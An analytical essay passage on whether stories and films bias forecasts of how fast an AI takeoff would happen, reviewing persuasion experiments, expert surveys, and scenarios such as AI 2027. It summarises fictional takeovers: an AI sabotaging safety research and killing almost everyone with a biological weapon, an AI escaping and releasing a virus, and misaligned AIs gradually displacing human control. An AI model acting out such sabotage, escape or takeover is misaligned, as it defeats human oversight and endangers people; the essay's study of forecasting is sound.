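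Later experiments showed that these findings don't always hold. In a study of a 1984 presidential debate, Levi and Pryor (1987) found that picturing a candidate's victory had little effect unless people also thought of reasons for it. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. Imagining it raised students' estimates of their risk when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, but lowered them when the symptoms were vague, such as an inflamed liver.

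The disease experiment is the closest laboratory support for the idea that people underrate gradual failure because it makes a poor story. Asking someone to imagine the slow erosion of human control might leave them thinking it less likely than before. But the students were reacting to how hard something was to imagine, and a dull future can be easy to picture, just as a tedious job is.

Research on reading comes closer to testing the effect of fiction. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had students read a story in which a psychiatric patient on day release stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed in the story agreed more with the beliefs it implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also noticed fewer parts that rang false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference.

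Green and Brock mostly measured absorption, because their attempts to control it had mixed success. A reader who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping, so the belief could have caused some of the absorption. Experiments that randomly assign stories avoid this problem. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled many of them and found a small but dependable effect on beliefs, a correlation of about 0.17. The effect can also grow over time. Appel and Richter (2007) hid false claims in a short story, and readers believed them more firmly two weeks later.

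These experiments show that a story can make an event seem more likely, and a fast takeoff is a sort of event. But the participants never estimated how long a process would take, so the results don't show whether a story's pace affects how fast readers expect things to happen.

### Films and warnings about AI

*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of research on how people use computers, quotes a study in which most participants responded to the term "AI" by describing science fiction films they had watched. This supports the first step of Bostrom's argument for good-story bias, that much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. The later steps need evidence that the films changed what people expect.

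Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) studied whether fiction changes attitudes to autonomous weapons. Americans who had seen more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to these weapons. The films may have caused the opposition, but people already uneasy about killer robots may also choose different films. Young and Carpenter asked about banning the weapons, so their results don't show whether fiction changes how fast people expect machines to improve.

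Random assignment keeps differences in people's tastes from skewing the results. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms or a benefit. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part in three online experiments. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout.

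So a few alarming sentences can change what people worry about. But a headline has no characters and doesn't show time passing, so this is evidence about warnings more than about stories. Readers might also become more worried because catastrophe seems likelier, worse or sooner, and the headlines could have changed any of these without affecting expectations about takeoff.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and advised against leading with extinction. They argued that such warnings had not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public, so they studied what stirs people rather than what people expect. However, one obstacle they list is that people tend to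 underestimate how quickly something grows if it keeps doubling. This would make a fast takeoff seem unlikely regardless of how many films someone had seen, so it works against the good-story bias.

Stories seem to influence people most on subjects where they have no settled opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments on a tool that uses AI to write each person an imagined scenario about a distant policy risk. The scenarios made the risk feel closer than an expert-written vignette did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. They also changed attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the vignette. On science funding, the change was only 0.16 and was not statistically significant compared with writing about an unrelated topic.

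Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in opinion on it. Most people have probably never considered how long a takeoff would last, so this evidence suggests that a vivid story could change their expectations quite a lot. AI researchers are more likely to have an opinion already.

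The closest thing to a test on researchers is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then gave each a randomly chosen short reading and asked them to rate the statements again. One reading came from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. Others were by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The baseline was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

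Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the *Wired* article. Field took this as a sign that readers' worldviews were settled, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. Comparing two groups of 22 after the reading would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, far larger than stories usually produce. Asking the same people before and after helps, but probably not enough to detect a modest effect.

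The experts' written comments are more revealing than the averages. Asked what was least plausible about the reading, one complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AIs will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another said people wrongly expect the risk to come from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms that accumulate. These experts gave drama as a reason for distrusting the dramatic version. Field did not ask any of them how long a takeoff would last.

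### Surveys of expected speed

Polls of the public ask about speed in a different sense. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. Respondents were judging the present pace rather than predicting the future one, so someone who expects progress to stall could still call the current pace too fast. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but this doesn't show how quickly they expected the threat to come.

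Researchers have answered more useful questions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published an early expert survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, in 2016 and posted it again in 2025. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 and compared their answers with those from similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. METR (2025), which measures AI abilities, ran a much smaller pilot with 8 experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

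| Prediction | Who answered | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI | Müller and Bostrom's experts | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | Müller and Bostrom's experts | 75% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of human-level AI | Grace and colleagues' researchers | 10% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
| The same within 30 years | Grace and colleagues' researchers | 50%, then 60% and 60% |
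| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of human-level AI | Grace and colleagues' researchers | 20% in all three years |
| AI progress at least three times faster for two years, before 2029 | METR's experts | 20% |
| The same | METR's superforecasters | 8% |

Two years is longer than the days or months of a fast takeoff, so the median researcher's probability of a fast takeoff must be below 10%. Expecting a fast takeoff is a minority view, but hardly a fringe one. In all three surveys, the median researcher also gave a 41–60% chance that a related argument was broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

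Researchers' answers to these questions about the speed of progress after human-level AI barely changed between 2016 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. In the last fourteen months of that period, their average forecast for when human-level AI would arrive moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the wording. It is hard to see the influence of either films or news in that pattern. However, the medians could hide individual changes in opposite directions, and the questions are so hypothetical that people may simply have given round numbers.

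Question wording had a large effect on timelines. Some respondents gave the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and others gave its probability by certain fixed years. The forecast was 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second. Any effect of a story would have to be detectable despite differences this large.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast, the opposite of what we would expect if films had inflated people's expectations. In late 2025, experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

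The public expects slower AI progress than superforecasters or experts do. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median forecasts for when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours: 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. Members of the public have fewer technical reasons for their views and have presumably seen plenty of films, so this counts against the idea that fiction generally speeds up expectations. However, the forecasts concern timelines rather than takeoff.

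METR's forecasters also showed that evidence can change how fast people expect AI to move. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. METR called the results only suggestive because so few people took part.

Fiction also plays little part in the arguments people give aloud. *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025, covers guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Its September 2026 version lists about a hundred chains of reasoning for optimism about extinction, and only two of them, from two speakers, blamed fiction. The two speakers argued that a century of robot-takeover stories had taught people to see a takeover as the logical next step. On the pessimistic side, four speakers described a hostile uprising that followed the pattern of *Terminator*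 or *Frankenstein*. Neither group discussed how long a takeoff would take. The count measures how often people mention fiction, not how often it affected them.

### An experiment on takeoff speed

None of the story experiments above measured expected takeoff speed, and the surveys that did measure it didn't vary what people had read. Testing whether fiction changes these expectations would take an experiment that does both.

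Participants would read one of four texts, chosen at random. Two would be short stories that differ only in pace, with a takeoff that lasts a weekend in one and ten years in the other. A third text would list the events of the weekend story without scenes or dialogue, to separate the effect of the storytelling from the effect of the information. The fourth would be an unrelated story of equal quality. Participants would then estimate how long a real takeoff would last and, in separate questions, say when they expect human-level AI to arrive and how worried they are. Without the separate questions, fear or a belief that AI will arrive soon could be mistaken for a belief that takeoff will be fast.

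Comparing the two stories would separate the effect of pace from that of alarm, and comparing the weekend story with the bare list would show whether the story form mattered. The researchers should ask again two weeks later to see whether the effect fades or grows, and give half the participants a differently worded question.

An experiment needs about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which means 1,600 people for four groups. Recruiting that many members of the public is easy, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were several times larger. It would be very hard with AI researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people to get 87 who finished the reading, and at that rate, getting 1,600 would take about 20,000 invitations.

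Realism would still be a problem. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, argue for experiments on technologies that do not yet exist, but concede that these face serious threats to validity and may need unusually immersive methods. A ten-minute story is also a weak substitute for the films people watched throughout childhood. A null result would show that one more story makes no difference, but those films could still matter.

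### What the participants read

Several of the people who developed the idea of fast takeoff mentioned fiction when they wrote about it. In his 1951 lecture, Turing predicted that machines would take control, and at that point referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which people destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken. The novel illustrated the outcome, but Turing expected machines to overtake people quickly because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

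I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He then remarked that "this point" was seldom made outside science fiction. "This point" most naturally refers to that sentence, including the proviso about control, rather than to the intelligence explosion, which he had argued for just before on the grounds that machines could design better machines. Good was crediting novelists with noticing what such a machine would mean. He did not say that they had given him the idea or its speed.

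Vernor Vinge is harder to divide this way because he was both a computer scientist and a novelist. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, credit him with the first published statement, in 1983, that a technological singularity was inevitable. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he named three causes: accelerating progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition, since people would do anything to build superintelligence first. He also wrote that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the problem, because they kept getting stuck when they tried to write specific stories about the future. For Vinge, then, the difficulty of writing a story was part of how the idea developed.

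In the 1993 paper, Vinge also wrote that developments people had expected to take a million years would probably happen in the next century, and added that the novelist Greg Bear had pictured the major changes happening in hours. (Bear's *Blood Music* is about intelligent cells, not computers.) This passage is the most direct link between fiction and speed in any of the founding texts. But Vinge presented the hours as Bear's idea and gave the three causes as his own reasons.

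Readers could also have met the idea outside fiction. Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated the growth in coal output and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The mathematician John von Neumann described something similar in a conversation that a colleague recorded in 1958.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the clearest account of influence. In an autobiographical page from about 2000, he described reading a passage in Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* as a teenager, on how prediction breaks down once people create intelligences greater than their own. He felt at once that Vinge was right and knew that he would spend his life on the subject. Claims about the influence of stories usually lack this kind of evidence, a first-person account in which the book came before the argument.

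The passage, however, comes from Vinge's commentary on a story in the book about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer has increased, not from the story itself. Yudkowsky probably would not have picked up the book if it weren't science fiction, but Vinge's argument persuaded him. The passage also does not mention days or months.

In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued for a rapid takeoff without relying on a story. He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research and that human-level AIs take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, although the number of doublings is infinite. This is a crude version of the hyperbolic growth that Thorstad criticizes.

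By 2008 he was relying on other arguments, about recursivity and the evolution of the human brain. He had also stopped thinking that a superintelligence would naturally be good and now thought it would be disastrous by default. He still expected a rapid takeoff. A sceptic could say that he started with that conclusion and kept finding new reasons for it. But several sound arguments can support the same conclusion, and he was evidently able to abandon an early belief, as he did about whether superintelligence would be good.

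Robin Hanson also read Vinge but reached a different conclusion. In 1998, ten years before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson organized an online discussion of Vinge's singularity, with contributions from Bostrom and the novelist David Brin. Hanson's own comment was sceptical. He does expect very rapid change, but on economic grounds. The world economy doubled far faster under farming than under foraging, and far faster again under industry, so he thinks another such shift could bring doubling times of weeks or months. He rejects the idea that a single machine will leave everyone behind.

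Bostrom knew Vinge's work too, and *Superintelligence* takes the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. Fisher and Severini note that he was more cautious than Vinge, since he made a posthuman future depend on trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible. According to a 2015 profile in *The New Yorker*, the book that changed his life as a teenager was an anthology of nineteenth-century German philosophy. Christiano has left no comparable account of his early reading, and his case for slow takeoff rests on economic growth and the history of technology. We can infer little from the missing account, because most people never write down what they read as teenagers.

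The differences between these four are hard to explain by what they read. At least three of them knew Vinge's argument, and they drew different expectations from it. Hanson and Yudkowsky both had firm views on pace, and each defended them with reasons that someone who had never read a novel could check.

Once people have encountered the idea of a fast AI takeoff, their colleagues may influence their expectations more than fiction does. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025. Those at the leading companies discussed self-improving AI regularly, with their managers' encouragement. Academics were more sceptical, and one doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher attributed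 the difference to first-hand experience of how fast the technology had improved. Others mentioned selection, since people who already believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for the companies. The interviewees were not a random sample, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part. But the reasons they gave for holding or hiding a belief about speed would apply equally to people who had never encountered fiction about AI.

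## What does writing a forecast as a story do to its pace?

Stories can affect a forecast both when someone writes it and when someone reads it. Someone writing a scenario, a forecast told as a dated sequence of events, has to decide what happens next, date it and continue to an ending. Those choices could make a takeoff look shorter or longer than the writer expects.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of recent years is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In March 2027 its AIs can do all its coding. By September they are better at AI research than any human, and in December they reach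 superintelligence.

The step from automated coding to superintelligence therefore takes about nine months, short enough to count as a fast takeoff. But the world gets some warning in late 2026, when the stock market is up 30% for the year, junior programmers are struggling to find work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

The ending is much slower. Lifland described it in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A committee of officials and company leaders sees signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and votes on whether to slow down. In the version the team thought more likely, the committee carries on. The AI has effectively won by the end of 2027, but it waits until 2030 to kill almost everyone with a biological weapon, because it first builds the robots, factories and power plants it needs to survive without people.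 A film-maker would probably have cut those two years. Lifland said the team had not thought much about the exact timing.

The authors called the pace of 2027 roughly their median guess, but thought progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Changes that take a year in the story could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The forecast covers both a very abrupt takeoff and a fairly gradual one, but the story can show only one pace.

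Lifland gave several reasons for choosing a story. He said people who warned of an AI takeover rarely worked out how one would happen from beginning to end, and that a concrete version gives critics something to disagree with. He also thought readers would find a story more pressing than an abstract argument and be more likely to finish it. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The introduction credits him with "the fun parts of the story" and the rest of the team with the boring ones.

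### The choice of year

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think an event is 50% likely to have happened. The mode is the year they think is most likely. For a new technology, the mode usually comes first, because the technology can arrive only so early but could be delayed almost indefinitely. AI Futures Project chose 2027 as its mode. It said so in the first footnote of *AI 2027* and added a more prominent notice to the introduction in November 2025.

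AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates at which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to match the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks:

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, as the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
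| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The story began at the lead author's median and stayed there when the median moved. Lifland explained that the team could easily update the figures for computing power, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes. This is the clearest documented case of the story form affecting a forecast's pace. The effect on the date was small, about a year by Kokotajlo's estimate, and the authors still thought 2027 was the most likely year.

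The medians have since moved back towards the scenario. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The team shortened its timelines slightly again that summer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Those dates assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, without governments slowing it down, so they aren't strictly comparable with all the earlier ones.

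Expected takeoff has also slowed. In the interview, Lifland put the median time from automated coding to superintelligence at two years, compared with nine months in the story, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten years. The summer update slowed the team's modelled takeoff somewhat further, because earlier versions left out the time a company needs to retrain its models whenever it finds a better method.

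A date in a title is hard to qualify, and Lifland thought the title was one reason so many people concentrated on the year. When the team published longer timelines, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated how much the team had changed its mind. The *Guardian*'s headline said that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

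### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, wrote that the scenario reads like a thriller but has the graphs and citations of a scientific paper, much like a Michael Crichton novel. He thought it used storytelling where it should have used forecasting. For example, the story never properly explains how OpenBrain builds its third major system, Agent-3. Instead, readers learn that the president has seen an early version in a briefing, and the plot moves on.

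His main argument was that the scenario depends on many unlikely things happening on time. If it needs eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, the chance that all eight happen is about 4 in 100 billion. He also wrote that a delay in any one of them pushes back everything after it.

The multiplication does not show that a fast takeoff is less likely than a slow one, because an equally detailed account of slow AI progress would also be extremely improbable. The 5% figure is also invented. Marcus wrongly expected AI agents that help with research to remain at the demonstration stage for years.

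Lifland and Kokotajlo have answered this kind of criticism by saying they knew the details were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving the AI's goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, because no specific guess about an AI's goals could be much more likely. He agreed with his interviewer that the real future will also contain many unlikely events. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with infinite time the team would have portrayed a range of futures.

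Marcus also praised the authors. He wanted people to worry more about AI and liked the scenario at first, but he came to think it would backfire by helping AI companies raise money and encouraging hawks in America and China. This objection is about the scenario's political effects, which could be bad even if the forecast were right.

His point about delays is stronger than his multiplication, and it applies to any forecast that consists of successive steps.

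### Adding up the likeliest steps

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, made the point about delays more precisely in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He described the scenario's method as repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Plans made this way for renovating a house or building a bike shed tend to turn out badly, because the most likely next step never includes the supplier going bankrupt. Wars, terrorist attacks and new laws can also delay AI by more than a lucky breakthrough can speed it up. Harms called the scenario "unrealistically smooth", although he was enthusiastic about it and thought a similar catastrophe in 2028 was the single most likely outcome.

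Lifland had noticed the same difficulty. If an upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will never include it, even though the chance of at least one such upheaval over thirty months is 60%. The authors therefore tried not to make the world too normal, and Lifland thought they should probably have gone further. But every strange event they added would give critics something to ridicule.

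The same habit can shorten a timeline even if nothing dramatic goes wrong. The following numbers are an illustration, not a reconstruction of *AI 2027* or any other published forecast.

Suppose AI has to get through four steps, one after another. Each step has a median length of 6 months and follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of its length follows a bell curve. With a spread (sigma) of 0.8, about two-thirds of such steps take between 2.7 and 13.4 months. A step can finish at most 6 months ahead of its median, but it can overrun by years. Two standard formulas give the most likely length and the average:

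most likely length = 6 × e^(−0.8²) ≈ 3.2 months

average length = 6 × e^(0.8²/2) ≈ 8.3 months

| Length chosen for each step | One step | Four steps added together |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 3.2 months | 13 months |
| Median | 6 months | 24 months |
| Average | 8.3 months | 33 months |

If the steps are independent, the median total is about 30 months. A writer who gives every step its most likely length ends up with a story that lasts 13 months. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but the whole sequence would finish that quickly less than one time in twenty. With four steps, there is a good chance that at least one overruns badly, and the story omits that overrun. Even giving each step its median length makes the total too short.

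Lifland expects the lengths of the four steps to be correlated, because if full automation of coding turns out to need little computing power, the next stage probably will too. In the extreme case, where all four steps are equally slow or equally fast, the median total is 24 months and the most likely total is 13. The story's timeline then matches the most likely total but is still only about half the median.

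When Lifland gave the interview, his median date for automated coding was 2032, and his median time from there to AI that matches top experts was about 1.25 years. But his median date for that second milestone was 2035, because each stage might take much longer than its median. A scenario that gave each stage its median length would reach the second milestone more than a year before his median date.

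None of this shows that *AI 2027* makes the mistake. It uses 2027 as the most likely year for the whole process, which is different from adding up the most likely length of each stage, and Lifland said he and his coauthors had no exact rule for deciding what to include. But a reader who treats the story's date as the date by which AI has an even chance of arriving will expect it too early, whichever method produced the date.

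### What dates make checkable

The best argument for a dated story is that people can later see where it went wrong. Kokotajlo describes a forecasting method in which he writes a detailed account of how he thinks the future will go, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and adjusts the rest of the forecast to the pace he observes.

By mid-2026, the team estimated that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027. The team assessed its own forecast, and concedes that the result depends on which measures it includes. In the same review, the team said its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It also thought the section "China Wakes Up", in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, had not come true.

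Harms had doubted that section a year earlier. He thought "X wakes up" was an evocative phrase but a poor description of how governments and societies change their minds, which they usually do gradually.

An earlier scenario shows a similar pattern. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a story about the years up to 2026, in which he correctly predicted AI models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject his general view, called the technical predictions "eerily accurate". But they said his predictions about AI's effects on society had mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he had admitted this. Two scenarios by overlapping authors are weak evidence, but they suggest that the parts about people, which also make a scenario read like a story, deserve the least trust.

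Critics can also check the calculations behind a scenario. Peter Johnson and others found faults in the model behind the *AI 2027* dates. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 after the team corrected those faults and accounted for evidence that AI was helping programmers less than expected.

Sometimes authors discover a problem while writing the story. The team wanted an ending in which humanity slows down long enough to be confident its AI is safe, but could not find a sequence of political events that seemed realistic. They settled for an ending in which people slow down for a few months and get lucky. In an abstract argument, the phrase "and then governments cooperate" would have hidden the difficulty.

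### Takeovers at other speeds

Yudkowsky and Soares put a fictional takeover in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company leaves an AI called Sable running overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous mathematical problems. That night Sable comes to see the company as an obstacle, and it later escapes and releases an engineered virus that leaves people dependent on AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route and claim confidence only in the outcome.

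Reviewers objected to the sudden change the plot depends on. Alexander, reviewing the book, thought the story sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction and relied too heavily on a convenient technical breakthrough. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book's argument needs a sudden jump in ability but barely defends one. Both criticisms are about pace and could hold even if the ending is right.

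Alexander had already tried to write takeovers without such a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* starts from Tom Davidson's economic model (the "compute-centric framework" of the title), in which people hand over much of the economy to millions of AIs of roughly human ability. In one story, the AIs are only partly on humanity's side, but their aims differ so much that they find it useful to keep laws and property, and humans survive as a poor minority with some rights. In another, governments see they are losing control but keep adopting AI to match their rivals. Alexander compares this to Native American leaders who invited European armies into their civil wars. In a third, a government offers comfortable retirement to any AI that admits it is misaligned.

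These stories have no dates and hardly any characters. Alexander felt bad about calling most of them scenarios, and described them as "stories some people mention" when explaining their thinking. They need not include a moment when the AIs go rogue. Alexander expected the whole conflict to fit into three or four years, which is faster than the comparison with colonial history suggests. He thought people might find the stories less like science fiction, because nothing godlike appears until late, or more like it, because rival factions fight. He thought they should instead ask how plausible the stories are.

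Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write this kind of story. In AI as Normal Technology, they reject fast takeoff and so see no need to imagine a world beyond the one they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than today's. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would be like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, because companies, laws and habits take time to change.

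The *AI 2027* team has asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035 or 2045, and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness in their theory. Narayanan and Kapoor think such forecasting makes sense only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon. Their position is consistent, since they believe that people's choices could lead to very different futures, but it leaves critics with fewer dates to check. They make some testable predictions without a story, for example that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections.

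### Whether slow scenarios are rarer

Some published scenarios are slow. The European think tank CFG published five futures that differ in how fast AI progresses and how few organizations control it, including one called "The Plateau". In 2026, Kokotajlo's team published its own slower story, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree in the story to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. The notes to an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe this as a proposal, not a prediction. The story is still eventful, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, and its slow pace depends on one dramatic event, the agreement between the two governments.

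There is some evidence that slow scenarios are harder to write. Lifland said that slower takeoffs are in some cases "harder to analyze", and that they feel less pressing because people can deal with them later. That lack of urgency would lead a forecaster to write fewer slow scenarios even if they were easy to write. *AI 2027* also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones came in. But his disappointment was about alternative scenarios in general, so it doesn't show that slow ones were especially scarce.

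Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched one long interview about the scenario. By 2026 millions had read it, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. Prospect described "AI as Normal Technology" as "much less hyped" than Kokotajlo's work, though Narayanan and Kapoor say the paper quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done.

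We can't attribute the difference in attention to pace alone. A popular blogger rewrote *AI 2027*, which also had an author known for an earlier successful forecast, interactive graphs and an ending in which everyone dies. The other work is an academic essay. *AI 2040* would make a fairer comparison, because the same team wrote it in much the same form but spread the events over many more years. If far fewer people read it, pace would be one possible reason, but a sequel that recommends a treaty might attract fewer readers whatever its pace.

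## Is resemblance to a story a good reason to doubt a forecast?

People who call fast takeoff a film plot usually mean that the resemblance is a reason to doubt it. Whether films influenced anyone is a separate question, because a forecast could be popular only because of *Terminator* and still come true.

### Generalizing from fictional evidence

Yudkowsky calls treating a story as if it were an observation "generalization from fictional evidence". He coined the term in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, and explained it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007).

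He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They did not believe the films had happened, but they cited the nuclear war in *Terminator* as a historical case, as if it had taken place on another planet.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a novel as evidence. Someone argued that brain-computer interfaces would not add much to intelligence, because the most advanced character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. The novel was, at most, evidence of Vinge's opinion.

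Novelists also can't express doubt about their own plots. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a mysterious black disc with 45%. A story has to choose one object, just as *AI 2027* had to show one pace.

His deeper objection was that stories determine which possibilities people consider at all. He measured evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A claim so detailed that it needs 100 bits to reach even odds starts at about 1 to 10³⁰. After 98 bits its odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and a few more bits would make it nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the claim worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is considering that possibility without the evidence needed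 to single it out.

The same reasoning works against sceptics. If a screenwriter picks an overnight takeover because audiences will enjoy it, and not because of how a real takeover would go, the film is no more evidence against a fast takeoff than for one. Yudkowsky mostly addressed people who use fiction as a guide, but he also wrote that forcing everyone to begin by refuting *Terminator* would be a good way to corrupt a debate. A refutation keeps attention on robot armies and who would win, instead of on the many ways of designing an AI. In his view, any influence that isn't evidence makes judgement worse on average.

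He did accept that fiction distorts in particular ways, and quoted Bostrom's example that nobody makes films about humanity suddenly going extinct. If fiction is biased in a known direction, a forecast's resemblance to fiction could be slight evidence about its accuracy.

### When the origin of a belief matters

Suppose a man says it will rain tomorrow because he dreamed it. The dream is not evidence for or against rain, so his listener should return to whatever she thought before he spoke. If he then shows her a weather chart, she should give it the same weight as if he had never had the dream.

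Readers can judge most of the case for fast takeoff on its merits, as they can the chart. They can check that Yudkowsky's series 2 + 1 + ½ + … never exceeds four years, and can question the assumption that computing speed keeps doubling, without knowing what he read as a teenager.

A forecast's origin matters more when the forecaster offers only a judgement. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of reaching human level. Readers give that number weight because they assume it reflects knowledge. If it came from films, it would deserve very little weight, and readers should fall back on their own estimates, which might be higher or lower. Bostrom's advice to lower the probability of dramatic futures corrects for this kind of influence, so it suits people whose sense of what is likely came from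 films but doesn't help someone who reached an estimate another way.

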